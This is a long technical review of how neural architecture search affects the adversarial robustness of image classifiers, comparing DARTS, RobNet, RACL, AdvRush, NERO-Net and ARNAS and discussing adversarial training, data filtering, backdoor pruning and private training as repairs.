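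The DARTS design is 27 points less accurate than the best design under the stronger PGD attack, but it is also 46 points less accurate on unaltered images. It keeps 64% of its ordinary accuracy under that attack, compared with 61% for the best design, so it is a poor classifier in general and not especially vulnerable to attack.

Across the whole search space, too, more accurate designs tend to be more robust. Wu and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the rank correlation on CIFAR-10 between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255 was 0.985. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the designs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

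Wu and colleagues stress that the two rankings diverge near the top, and that searches find more robust designs when they score candidates under attack. Both statements are true, but the gain is tiny, at 0.3 percentage points for local search under the stronger PGD attack. Even the most accurate of 150 random designs comes within about a point of the best robust accuracy in the space.

The ten most robust designs on CIFAR-10 have similar wiring, with 3×3 convolutions on most connections and a skip connection in one particular position. So skip connections don't always reduce robustness after adversarial training. A robust cell also doesn't need all six connections. At 8/255, the PGD accuracy of the best design with two zero operations is only about one point lower than that of the best design with none, while the best design with four is 16 points lower.

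The designs also ranked similarly on all three datasets. This is mildly reassuring for developers who reuse a published cell on new data, although all three consist of small photographs.

### Testing before retraining can mislead

A developer might hope to predict which designs will retrain well by attacking them before retraining. This can be checked with a dataset that Jung, Lukasik and Keuper published in 2023, for which they had already attacked the networks of the same search space after ordinary training. They found that wiring also matters after ordinary training, with average accuracy under attack ranging from 20% to 41% among networks with the same number of weights.

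Wu and colleagues compared the two sets of results on CIFAR-10. The table gives the rank correlation of several measurements with PGD accuracy after adversarial training. Every attack used a limit of 8/255.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Ordinary accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
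| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

Wu and colleagues take the low figure in the last row as a warning that a design which looks robust in the older dataset may not be robust after adversarial training, which seems right. The figure is probably low because PGD at this limit defeats nearly every network with ordinary training, as Pang and colleagues also found. When almost all the scores are close to zero, small chance differences determine the ranking.

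The second row is more useful to a developer, though the paper gives it little emphasis. Accuracy on unaltered images, which every developer measures anyway, predicts the outcome of adversarial training far better than the results of running PGD on the model beforehand do.

Even a correlation this high across 6,466 designs is little help in comparing two good ones, because much of it comes from the difference between designs that work and designs that barely do. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, DARTS and DrNAS were 0.1 points apart but responded quite differently to adversarial training.

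### If the developer can retrain but not redesign

Retraining can still be worth a great deal. Averaged over the FGSM and PGD tests at both limits, the best design in NAS-RobBench-201 reaches about 60%, whereas the best in the older dataset reaches about 30% after ordinary training. (The 41% above comes from a different average.)

The developer cannot change how their design compares with others that receive the same training. If it is among the better designs in a space like this one, a new search could add only a point or two, and retraining alone is a sensible choice. If it resembles the one DARTS picked, recovering the missing 27 points requires new wiring, at least with this training recipe. Poor ordinary accuracy is a good warning of the second case. If ordinary accuracy is already high, the only reliable test is to train the design adversarially and attack the result.

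Wu and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs, so networks that learn slowly may have looked worse than they would after longer training. Pang and colleagues see the same bias in the searches, and it could exaggerate the spread. The benchmark also contains only convolutional networks from one small search space.

In larger networks, the choice of design seems to matter even among good candidates. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares designs after standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. WRN-28-10, a widely used hand-designed network with 36.5 million weights, kept 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A searched design with about half as many weights kept 57.7% and was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Making the searched design almost seven times larger added only 2.3 points. The six-point gap between the first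 two designs is unlikely to be due to chance, since the reported variation between runs is about 0.3 points. However, these figures come from the paper that proposes the search, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### What the retrained model still gets wrong

The best design in NAS-RobBench-201 still misclassifies more than half of the images under PGD attacks at 8/255, the perturbation limit used in its training. Its accuracy falls to 17.7% at 16/255 and 0.8% at 32/255. Adversarial training does not produce general resistance to altered images, and a developer has to choose the limit in advance.

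Some of the measured robustness could also be false, because a network can defeat PGD merely by having gradients that point in unhelpful directions. An attack that doesn't use gradients may do better against such a network. To check for this, Wu and colleagues ran a black-box attack at 3/255 on the best design for each number of zero operations. PGD was stronger on all but the sparsest design, where accuracy was 44.3% under the black-box attack and 45.3% under PGD. That difference is small, and overall the checks suggest that the robustness is real.

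Adversarial training also lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images. The WRN-28-10 above scored 84.6% on them, while the WideResNet that Pang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 96.8%. The two networks may differ in size, but if the figures are roughly comparable, the robust model makes nearly five times as many mistakes. *VanillaBench* (2026) matches robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss. The robust CIFAR-10 models in its collection range in accuracy from 82% to 94% on unaltered images and from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

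Wu and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained models on 15 kinds of image corruption that can occur without an attacker, including blur, noise and fog. At the highest severity, the designs that better resisted PGD at 8/255 also tended to do better on 14 of the 15. They tended to do worse when the contrast was changed (rank correlation −0.574).

Training on one set of attacks also does not protect equally against others. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) examines models that detect network intrusions, none of which came from an architecture search. Adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, but the improvement varied with the attack and with the attacked examples used in training. The detectors also learned to label attacked inputs as a separate class, so the figures do not apply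 directly to image classifiers.

### Other attacks need other repairs

Adversarial training defends against evasion. Poisoning, backdoors and membership inference each need a different repair, and Pang and colleagues didn't test any of those repairs on their searched models. It is an open question whether searched models respond to them as unevenly as they did to adversarial training.

If the training set is poisoned, the developer can filter the data and retrain the model. One way is to train a preliminary model and discard examples whose labels it gives a very low probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has mislabelled 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the filter removes 90% of those but also 5% of the correctly labelled ones. This leaves 38,000 correct labels and 1,000 wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 2.6%. The filter may also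 discard unusual but correct examples, which are often the most useful for training.

Adversarial training does not replace filtering. The min-max formula assumes every label *y*<sub>i</sub> is correct, so if a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", training teaches the model to answer "dog" for that picture and for every small alteration of it.

To remove a backdoor, a developer can prune the network by running clean images through it and deleting neurons that hardly respond, since the backdoor may be using them. They can then fine-tune the model, training it a little further on clean images, to recover lost accuracy and weaken what is left of the backdoor. Both steps require clean data that the developer trusts. Pruning can fail if the trigger works through neurons that the model also needs for clean images, because deleting them also makes the model less accurate on those images.

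In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor is in the weights, so retraining from random weights on clean data would remove it, whether or not adversarial images are added to the training. A backdoor hidden in the architecture can survive this retraining. A model without any backdoor is still vulnerable to evasion attacks such as PGD, which need no hidden trigger.

Against membership inference, the developer can use private training, which limits how much the model can learn from any one example. For a batch of *B* examples with gradients *g*<sub>i</sub>, the usual version replaces the average gradient with

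$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

The minimum shortens any gradient longer than *C* to length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays the same. Adding or removing one patient's record can then change the sum by at most *C*, and the random noise *z* helps hide a change of that size. The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn, so stronger privacy usually lowers accuracy.

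Private training limits the influence of each example, so it may weaken a poisoning attack that relies on a few examples, but it can do little about thousands of wrong labels. It also does not train the model on altered images, so there is no particular reason to expect it to protect against PGD.

Repairing one weakness can make another worse. Adversarial training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images, and the label-only membership attack identifies training images by their unusually large distance from a boundary. If the boundary moves less around images the model has never seen, the training images become easier to identify. A developer who retrains a hospital's model to resist evasion should therefore test again whether it reveals whose records it learned from.

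## What happened when the DARTS search was changed in simple ways?

Pang and colleagues also changed the wiring of the DARTS cell, which retraining does not alter. They wanted to counter the shallow structure and skip connections that they blame for the cell's weakness. The new cells held up better against four of the five attacks and worse against poisoned data. They present this as a way to build robustness into the search, but they probably made the new cells by editing a finished one.

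### Two changes and two ways to make each

To get a deeper cell, a developer can rewire a finished one so that its nodes form a longer chain. The alternative is to change how the search scores candidates. DARTS judges each blend α after a single training step on the model weights, and Pang and colleagues suggest taking more steps, for example five:

$$w_0=w,\qquad w_{k+1}=w_k-\xi\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{train}(w_k,\alpha),\qquad w^*(\alpha)\approx w_5$$

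Deep cells tend to learn slowly, so the four extra steps give them a little more time to learn before the search evaluates them. Training the final network takes about 312,000 steps at the settings Pang and colleagues used, so it is hard to say whether four more would change which cell the search selects. The extra steps also slow the search.

A developer can reduce the number of skip connections by replacing them with convolutions in the finished cell, or by multiplying α<sub>skip</sub> by a number γ between 0 and 1 during the search. In the earlier example, the α values were 1.0 for a convolution, 0.0 for pooling and 1.2 for a skip connection. If γ is 0.5, the skip connection's value counts as 0.6. Its share falls from 47% to 33%, the convolution's rises to 49%, and the search keeps the convolution.

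This rule has the opposite effect when α<sub>skip</sub> is negative. Suppose the convolution has a value of −0.6 and the skip connection −1.0. An ordinary search would rank the convolution higher, but the modified search halves −1.0 to −0.5 and ranks the skip connection higher. This could easily happen, because the values start at zero and can move either way. Subtracting a fixed amount from α<sub>skip</sub> would avoid the problem.

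### Did anyone change the search?

Pang and colleagues tested three variants. DARTS-i has a deeper cell, DARTS-ii has 3×3 convolutions in place of the skip connections, and DARTS-iii has both changes. The researchers discuss all three under "in-NAS mitigation", and parts of their text read as if they had run the search with five steps.

Two of the variants, DARTS-ii and DARTS-iii, are described as replacing the skip connections in DARTS and DARTS-i with convolutions, which is a repair made after the search.

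Their description of DARTS-i is ambiguous, but the guide to their code, *Artifact Appendix*, makes it clearer. According to the guide, one script can generate all three variants ("diy_deep", "diy_noskip" and "diy_deep_noskip") from DARTS_V2, a finished DARTS cell. The guide mentions extra training steps and the multiplier γ only as alternatives, and its instructions for reproducing the experiments don't include a new search. A modified search could have found the deep cell first, with the script merely recreating it, but editing by hand is the simpler explanation.

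Developers who reuse a published cell can make the same edits without running a search. But this also means the experiment provides no evidence that five training steps or a smaller α<sub>skip</sub> would lead DARTS to cells like these.

A more dependable change to the search, which Pang and colleagues did not try, would be to restrict the search space to deep cells without skip connections. The original DARTS space has 180 ways to choose a cell's connections, and 24 of them put all four intermediate nodes in a single chain, which is as deep as a cell can be. Allowing only those 24 and removing the skip connection from the list of operations would leave about 40 million possible cells, or 4% of the original number.

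The size of the change in depth is also unclear. In both the 2021 preprint and the published version, Pang and colleagues give DARTS-i a depth of 5, but they give the original DARTS cell a depth of 3 in a table and 2 in the text. The table is probably right, which would mean the depth rose from 3 to 5. A cell with four intermediate nodes can reach a depth of 5 only if the final connection to the output counts. By the same count, a depth of 2 would mean that all four nodes take their input directly from the cell's inputs. The width would then be 4*c*, but the table gives 3*c*.

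### Results on evasion, backdoors and privacy

Pang and colleagues attacked the original cell and the three variants on CIFAR-10 with the same settings as in their main experiments. The membership column gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Design | Evasion, easiest target | Evasion, hardest target | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to backdoor | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
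| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| DARTS-i (deeper) | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| DARTS-ii (no skip connections) | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| DARTS-iii (both) | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

The next table gives the share of each weakness that the edits removed. For evasion and backdoors, this is the fall in the success rate divided by the original rate. For membership inference, only the part of the AUC above 0.5 is useful to the attacker, so the share for DARTS-iii is (0.562 − 0.527)/(0.562 − 0.5), or 56%.

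| Design | Evasion, easiest target | Evasion, hardest target | Backdoor success | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS-i | 12% | 16% | 10% | 45% |
| DARTS-ii | 7% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| DARTS-iii | 18% | 24% | 16% | 56% |

Most evasion attempts still succeed even with both changes, but the changes did well at repairing the extra weakness of searched models, which was the aim. According to *Artifact Appendix*, PGD should succeed about 10 percentage points more often against searched models than against hand-designed ones on CIFAR-10. DARTS-iii lowered the success rate by 18 to 21 points, so it may be about as hard to evade as a typical hand-designed network.

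The evasion test probably used 128 images, rather than the 1,000 used in the main experiment. All eight percentages correspond to a whole number of images out of 128. For example, 111 out of 128 is 86.7%, and 84 out of 128 is 65.6%. If the test had used 1,000 images, the chance of such a match would be less than one in a million. The fall from 111 successes to 84 is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of images. But DARTS-i and DARTS-ii differ by only three images on the hardest target, so the test can't show which change helps more.

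The attacks were also short, as in the main experiment. Against the easiest target, PGD took at most three steps of 2/255, so it could move a colour value by no more than 6/255 from its starting point, although the limit was 8/255. Removing the skip connections may slow down an attack that follows the gradient without making the model much safer. Running PGD for many more steps or using an attack that doesn't need gradients could test this, but Pang and colleagues report neither for the variants.

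Deepening the cell weakened the backdoor most, lowering its success rate by more than nine points, whereas replacing the skip connections alone lowered it by about one. Deepening the cell also increased the loss of ordinary accuracy from 2.7 to 4.6 points. The larger loss makes the backdoor easier to notice, but a victim who doesn't notice it ends up with a worse model.

The largest proportional improvement was in resistance to membership inference, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The attack in the main experiment used 2,000 images. With that many, chance typically shifts an AUC near 0.5 by about 0.013, and the difference between two such scores by about 0.018. The fall of 0.035 for DARTS-iii is only about twice what chance would typically produce, and the differences among the three variants are too small to distinguish from chance. The test may also share the biased choice of images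 that Huang and colleagues found in the main privacy experiment. They also found that convolutions tend to increase leakage, which suggests that DARTS-ii should leak more than DARTS. DARTS-ii scored slightly lower, but the test is too imprecise to contradict that finding.

### Harder to copy

Pang and colleagues found that the deeper cells were considerably harder to copy, and that removing the skip connections helped slightly more. *Artifact Appendix* reports that depth raised cross-entropy by about 0.5. The gap between searched and hand-designed models was about 0.3, so depth appears to more than close it. If the victim model is nearly certain of its answers, a rise of 0.5 means the replica typically gives those answers about 40% less probability, since e<sup>−0.5</sup> is about 0.61.

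Part of this effect may come from the replica. In one of the main copying tests, the attacker used the same architecture as the victim and trained the replica for 50 epochs. If Pang and colleagues did the same here, the replica was a deep cell that learns slowly, and the copy might have been poor for that reason alone. A real attacker could realistically choose a design that learns faster, since a DenseNet replica copied DARTS more closely than a DARTS replica did in the main experiment.

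### Easier to poison

By contrast, when Pang and colleagues poisoned the training data by randomly relabelling part of it, the variants lost more accuracy than the original cell, especially the two deeper variants. *Artifact Appendix* reports that the extra loss was about 7 percentage points, give or take 3, with 40% of the labels changed.

Pang and colleagues suggest that deep cells have trouble fitting any data. Fitting the wrong labels less closely should help, but these cells also fit the correct labels less closely, which lowers their accuracy. The same difficulty may explain why the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy more in the deeper cells.

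It is plausible that the deeper cells lose more because they learn slowly, but this seems to conflict with Pang and colleagues' explanation of the main poisoning result, which they attribute to fast learning. Both effects could be real, with an intermediate speed working best. But unless someone can predict which effect will dominate, the theory fits any result and gives a developer little guidance.

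The length of training could also matter. Pang and colleagues trained the poisoned models for 50 epochs but don't say how long they trained the clean comparison models. Suppose a deep cell reaches 97% accuracy on clean data after 600 epochs but only 92% after 50 (invented numbers). If the comparison model was trained for 600 epochs, 5 points of the measured drop in accuracy would come from stopping early, not poisoning. Training both models to completion would rule this out.

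If the result holds, whether to use a deeper cell depends on which attacks the developer expects. A company that trains on carefully checked images and sells access to its model has more to fear from copying and evasion than from poisoned data, so a deeper cell may suit it. If strangers supply the labels, a deeper cell could be a mistake. Filtering the data first would reduce the risk, though nobody has shown by how much for these cells.

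### What the edits say about the cause

The three variants are better evidence about wiring than comparisons between unrelated networks, because they start from the same cell. They support the claim that depth and skip connections affect how easy a model is to attack, but they don't fully isolate either feature. DARTS-ii replaces skip connections, which have no weights, with convolutions, which do, so it has extra weights as well as fewer skip connections. Replacing the skip connections with pooling, which also has no weights, would help separate the two effects.

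The experiment also covers only one search method, and all the results above come from CIFAR-10. AmoebaNet, DrNAS and PDARTS already have cells of depth 4, so they have less room to deepen and may gain less. *Artifact Appendix* recommends running the scripts three to five times to reduce randomness, but the published table gives a single figure for each result and doesn't show how much it varied between runs.

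It's also unclear whether the benefit would remain after adversarial training, because Pang and colleagues don't report retraining the variants that way. The most robust designs in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which covers a different search space, had a skip connection. Removing every skip connection may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who plans to use adversarial training.

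The most important omission for developers is the test accuracy of the three variants before an attack. Pang and colleagues warn that their changes tend to reduce model performance, and the guide to their code tells developers to check that the edits don't reduce it too much. The original DARTS network scored 97.0% on CIFAR-10, and a developer would need the same figure for DARTS-iii to judge whether the added protection is worth having.

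## Can a search be made to look for robust models directly?

Pang and colleagues improved the DARTS cell, apparently without running a new search. Other researchers have searched for robust designs from the start. Some attack the candidates during the search, some penalise a property linked to fragility, and some evolve designs that score well on both clean and attacked images.

RobNet, RACL and AdvRush, the best-known examples of the first two approaches, are from 2019 to 2021, so their results are dated. NERO-Net, which uses evolution, is from 2026. Each search seems to produce better networks than the ones its developers chose for comparison, at least on some tests. But when the older designs get the same adversarial training as the best design from an ordinary search, and both face a stronger attack, the older designs' lead almost disappears.

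### Attacking the candidates

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, created RobNet by putting adversarial training inside the supernet. Each cell in their search space has 14 possible connections, and each connection can carry a convolution, a skip connection, both or neither. That gives 4<sup>14</sup>, or about 270 million, possible cells. If *a* is a design drawn at random, the search looks for the shared weights *w* that solve

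$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B_\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w,a}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

This is the usual problem of adversarial training, averaged over designs as well as images.

For each batch of images, the program switches off a random set of operations, which leaves a single design. It attacks that design with seven steps of PGD, updates the weights the design uses, and switches the operations back on. Since the designs share weights, each update also partly trains many other designs.

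The shared weights don't suit any one design perfectly, so Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 designs, gave each three more epochs of adversarial training and then attacked it with PGD. The designs averaged 50.3% robust accuracy, though many fell far below that. The extra epochs add up to fifteen adversarial training runs of 200 epochs, a common length in later papers, not counting the supernet's own training.

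Guo and colleagues mainly looked for patterns among robust designs rather than a single best design. They fitted a simple linear classifier that used only the wiring to distinguish the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust, with 98.7% accuracy. Almost every possible operation, including skip connections, counted in favour of robustness, so densely wired cells did best. Denser cells also do more computation, so it is hard to tell whether the pattern or the size is responsible.

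They then let every cell in the network have its own wiring. This space is far too large to sample in the same way, so they first filtered out unpromising designs. For each cell *l*, the program computes a matrix *G*<sub>l</sub> that summarises how the cell's output relates to its input, and compares the matrix for each clean image *x* with the one for its attacked version *x*′:

$$L_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\|G_l(x)-G_l(x')\big\|_2^2$$

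Designs with a large distance in the later cells tend to lose a lot of accuracy under attack, so the program rejects them before training them further.

The resulting network, RobNet-free, kept 52.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255. DenseNet-121, the strongest hand-designed network in the comparison, kept 47.5%. WRN-28-10 kept 46.9%, despite having more than six times as many weights as RobNet-free. Guo and colleagues adversarially trained all of these networks before the test.

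### Penalising fragile designs

An attack on every candidate is expensive, so some searches measure a substitute. RACL, introduced by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network's constant is λ, then

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

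A small λ means that small alterations have small effects. RACL estimates λ from the constants of the individual operations. A skip connection has a constant of 1, as does max pooling, and the zero operation has a constant of 0. For a convolution, the constant is the most that its weights can stretch any input, which the program approximates by applying the weights repeatedly to a test vector. RACL then combines these numbers:

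$$\lambda\le C\prod_{k=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o$$

Here *N* is the number of cells, β<sup>(i,j)</sup> is the weight of the connection from node *i* to node *j*, α<sub>o</sub> is the weight of operation *o* on that connection, and *C* covers the parts of the network that the search cannot change.

The earlier blend was 39% convolution, 14% pooling and 47% skip connection. If the convolution's constant is 3 and the others are 1, the blend's constant is 1.78, and shifting weight from the convolution to the skip connection lowers it. The penalty therefore favours skip connections over any convolution with a constant above 1, which is the opposite of what Pang and colleagues recommend.

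RACL doesn't learn a single value for each α and β. It learns a probability distribution for each, and requires the estimated constant to stay below a target λ\* with probability η, which Dong and colleagues set to 0.9:

$$\Pr[\lambda\le\lambda^*]\ge\eta$$

The search alternates between updating the model weights and adjusting these distributions. If the distributions violate the requirement, the program adds a penalty to the loss and increases the penalty until they meet it. When the search ends, the program keeps the strongest operations, as DARTS does.

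Dong and colleagues then retrained the design adversarially. It kept 49.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 47.9% for DenseNet-121, 44.9% for DARTS and 41.9% for PC-DARTS, the method their search builds on. The search ran for 50 epochs, the same as DARTS, and needed no adversarial attacks.

The formula's estimate can be lower than the true constant, so it works as a score but not as an upper limit. Suppose two nodes both read directly from the cell's input, one with a constant of 0.1 and the other with a constant of 1. The formula multiplies the constants and gives 0.1, but the second node passes the full change on to the cell's output.

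Even a correct limit would not be enough. According to a result in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), a network with constant λ cannot change its answer if

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt2}{2\lambda}\;\text{margin}(x)$$

where the margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten makes λ ten times smaller, but the margin shrinks too and no answer changes. The requirement is also very strict. An alteration of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, so with a margin of 5 the result applies only if λ is about 2 or less. At 1.78 per cell, a chain of 20 cells would have a constant of about 100,000. Only attacks on the finished network can show whether RACL's penalty worked.

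AdvRush, published by Mok and colleagues in 2021, penalises a rough loss surface around the input. It rests on the claim, as *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* summarises it, that a smooth surface indicates an intrinsically robust network whatever the training method. A standard way to measure roughness is to compare the gradient at an image with the gradient a small step *h* away in some direction *z*:

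$$R(x)=\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

A search can add a multiple of this measure to the validation loss as a penalty and otherwise proceed like DARTS. Each measurement takes two image gradients, compared with seven for a seven-step PGD attack, but the search must also differentiate the penalty.

The design that AdvRush found is slightly more robust than the DARTS cell after the same adversarial training, but the method did much worse than random search in the search space that Wu and colleagues tested.

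### Is a smooth loss a weakness or a strength?

Pang and colleagues blame smooth loss surfaces for the weakness of searched models, whereas AdvRush selects for smoothness. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different loss surfaces.

A network's loss depends on both its weights and its input. Pang and colleagues focus mainly on the weights, while AdvRush focuses mainly on the input.

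Adversarial training seems to push these two kinds of smoothness in opposite directions. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis et al., 2022) plotted nine of the top CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, as examples of smooth surfaces. By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019) found that an ordinarily trained model had the smoothest surface and that training on FGSM or PGD images made it sharper, in plots that appear to show the loss over the weights. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reports the same effect in a much simpler model.

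The claims conflict on one point. The searched models that Pang and colleagues plotted were flatter than the hand-designed ones, even around individual images, yet easier to attack, and all of them had ordinary training. If smoothness around the input indicates robustness under any training method, the plots should have shown the searched models to be less flat than the hand-designed ones.

The slope of the surface could explain this. For a small alteration δ, the loss can rise to at most

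$$\ell(x+\delta)\le\ell(x)+\|g\|\,\|\delta\|+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where *g* is the gradient at the image and κ limits how quickly the gradient changes. A smooth surface has a small κ, but *g* may still be large. Take an alteration of length 0.03 and two invented networks. One has a slope of 100 and no curvature, so its loss can rise by 3. The other has a slope of 10 and a κ of 2,000, so its loss can rise by at most 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The smoother network is the easier one to attack.

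Adversarial training reduces the slope, so curvature may matter more among adversarially trained networks, where AdvRush's results are strongest. Among ordinarily trained networks, differences in slope could easily matter more than differences in curvature. This would reconcile the two findings, but it is a conjecture. Testing it would require training the same networks both ways and measuring *g* and κ around the same images.

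*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) uses "smooth" in a third sense, unrelated to either claim. It replaces activation functions that have a sharp corner, such as the common ReLU, with rounded versions.

### Evolving for clean and attacked accuracy

All the searches above end with adversarial training. *NERO-Net* leaves it out of the search, in order to find wiring that is robust by itself. It trains each candidate in the ordinary way and gives it a fitness score:

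$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2A}$$

*C* is the accuracy on clean images, and *A* is the share of correctly classified images that the model still gets right under a one-step FGSM attack at 8/255. With β = 4, the value the developers chose, *C* counts for much more than *A*. The best design in the search had *C* = 87.5% and *A* = 33.3%, for a score of 0.798. Raising *C* by ten points would add 0.077 to that score, while raising *A* by ten points would add only 0.027.

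The search starts from the network NSGA-Net, which came from an earlier evolutionary search and had shown some resistance to simple attacks. In each generation, the program makes four altered copies of the current best design by adding, removing or duplicating layers, changing connections or adjusting settings. It trains each copy for 10 to 30 minutes, scores it and keeps the best. Until the average score reaches 0.80, only clean accuracy counts, so that the search doesn't reward networks that can't classify anything.

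A model that gives the same answer to nearly every image can also look robust, because its few correct answers are hard to change. The program therefore penalises any candidate that puts more than 90% of images into one class.

Each of the five runs evaluated 400 candidates over 100 generations, equivalent to roughly 3 to 8 days of training on one GPU. The table compares the best design with NSGA-Net after longer training. Robust accuracy here is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under attack, calculated where necessary by multiplying *C* by *A*. The length limit caps the total size of the alteration at 0.5, instead of capping the change to each colour value.

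| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary | FGSM, 8/255 | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary | PGD (20 steps), 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | PGD (20 steps), length limit | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial | Two AutoAttack methods, length limit | 51.6% | 59.7% |

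The search succeeded by its own score, since the new network resists FGSM better. But this robustness disappears under PGD, as the paper acknowledges. After adversarial training, the new design is six points worse than the one the search started from, at the same limit the search used.

The new network has 26.7 million weights, eight times as many as NSGA-Net. The NERO-Net team suggests that it needs more training or a training recipe better suited to its size. That may be true, but they haven't tested it. They emphasize the eight-point advantage under the length limit more, since the search never considered that limit. The advantage is real, but a larger network might have had it without any search for robustness.

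### How much of the gain comes from the search

Most of the measured robustness of RobNet, RACL and AdvRush comes from adversarial retraining, a remedy applied after the search. The results for RACL show this clearly, because Dong and colleagues also tested it without that retraining. Under ten steps of PGD, RACL kept 1.9% accuracy and PC-DARTS 0.2%. With adversarial training, and under 20 steps, they kept 49.3% and 41.9%. RACL's design added about 2 points over PC-DARTS without the retraining and about 7 with it, while the retraining added about 47 points to RACL's accuracy.

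Those 7 points depend on how well the comparison network was trained. In the same experiment, DARTS kept 44.9%. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, which introduced the ARNAS method, lists DARTS at 50.5% under 20-step PGD with the same limit. The 5.6-point difference between these two DARTS results is larger than RACL's reported advantage over DARTS.

The ARNAS paper gives CIFAR-10 results for all these designs after adversarial training and under AutoAttack. P-DARTS, a descendant of DARTS, searches only for accuracy.

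| Design | How it was chosen | Ordinary accuracy | PGD (20 steps) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 84.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 86.0% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| DARTS | Search for accuracy | 85.2% | 50.5% | 46.8% |
| P-DARTS | Search for accuracy | 85.4% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| RobNet-free | Search for robustness | 85.0% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| RACL | Search for robustness | 84.0% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
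| AdvRush | Search for robustness | 85.6% | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| ARNAS | Search for robustness | 85.9% | 55.9% | 52.7% |

RobNet-free's lead of 5.1 points over DenseNet-121 shrinks to 1.1. RobNet, RACL and AdvRush beat P-DARTS by only 0.04 to 0.8 points, although P-DARTS was designed without regard to attacks. Differences this small could be due to chance, because when the same network was trained ten times in the NERO-Net study, its results under AutoAttack typically varied by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

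ARNAS (2024) is the exception, beating P-DARTS by four points. It attacks the supernet during the search and combines the gradients of the clean and attacked losses so that each step lowers both. It also changes the search space by letting later cells differ from earlier ones and by keeping the network from getting wider in its last third, where designs of this kind normally double in width.

The search space seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. When the ARNAS team used the conventional layout, their design kept 51.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about the same as P-DARTS. Letting the later cells differ raised this to 52.4%, and keeping the last third narrower raised it to 55.9%. The narrower layout also requires more than twice as much computation as P-DARTS. The idea for it came from human researchers, as Hanxun Huang and colleagues had already found that reducing the width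 of a network's last stage can make it more robust.

The training that candidates receive before scoring also affects which designs a search finds. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists RobNet-free at 37.0% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, well behind DARTS at 50.6%, although RobNet-free is ahead after adversarial training. NERO-Net shows the opposite pattern because its search scored candidates after ordinary training. A developer who plans to retrain the winner adversarially should therefore score candidates after adversarial training, even if that training is brief.

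### Weak tests choose weak designs

A search has to test hundreds or thousands of candidates, which strongly favors an attack that takes little compute. NERO-Net also had a better reason for using FGSM. PGD would have reduced the accuracy of nearly every ordinarily trained candidate to zero, so the search could not have ranked them. But FGSM accuracy may add little information beyond clean accuracy, since clean accuracy was the slightly better predictor of robustness after adversarial training in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

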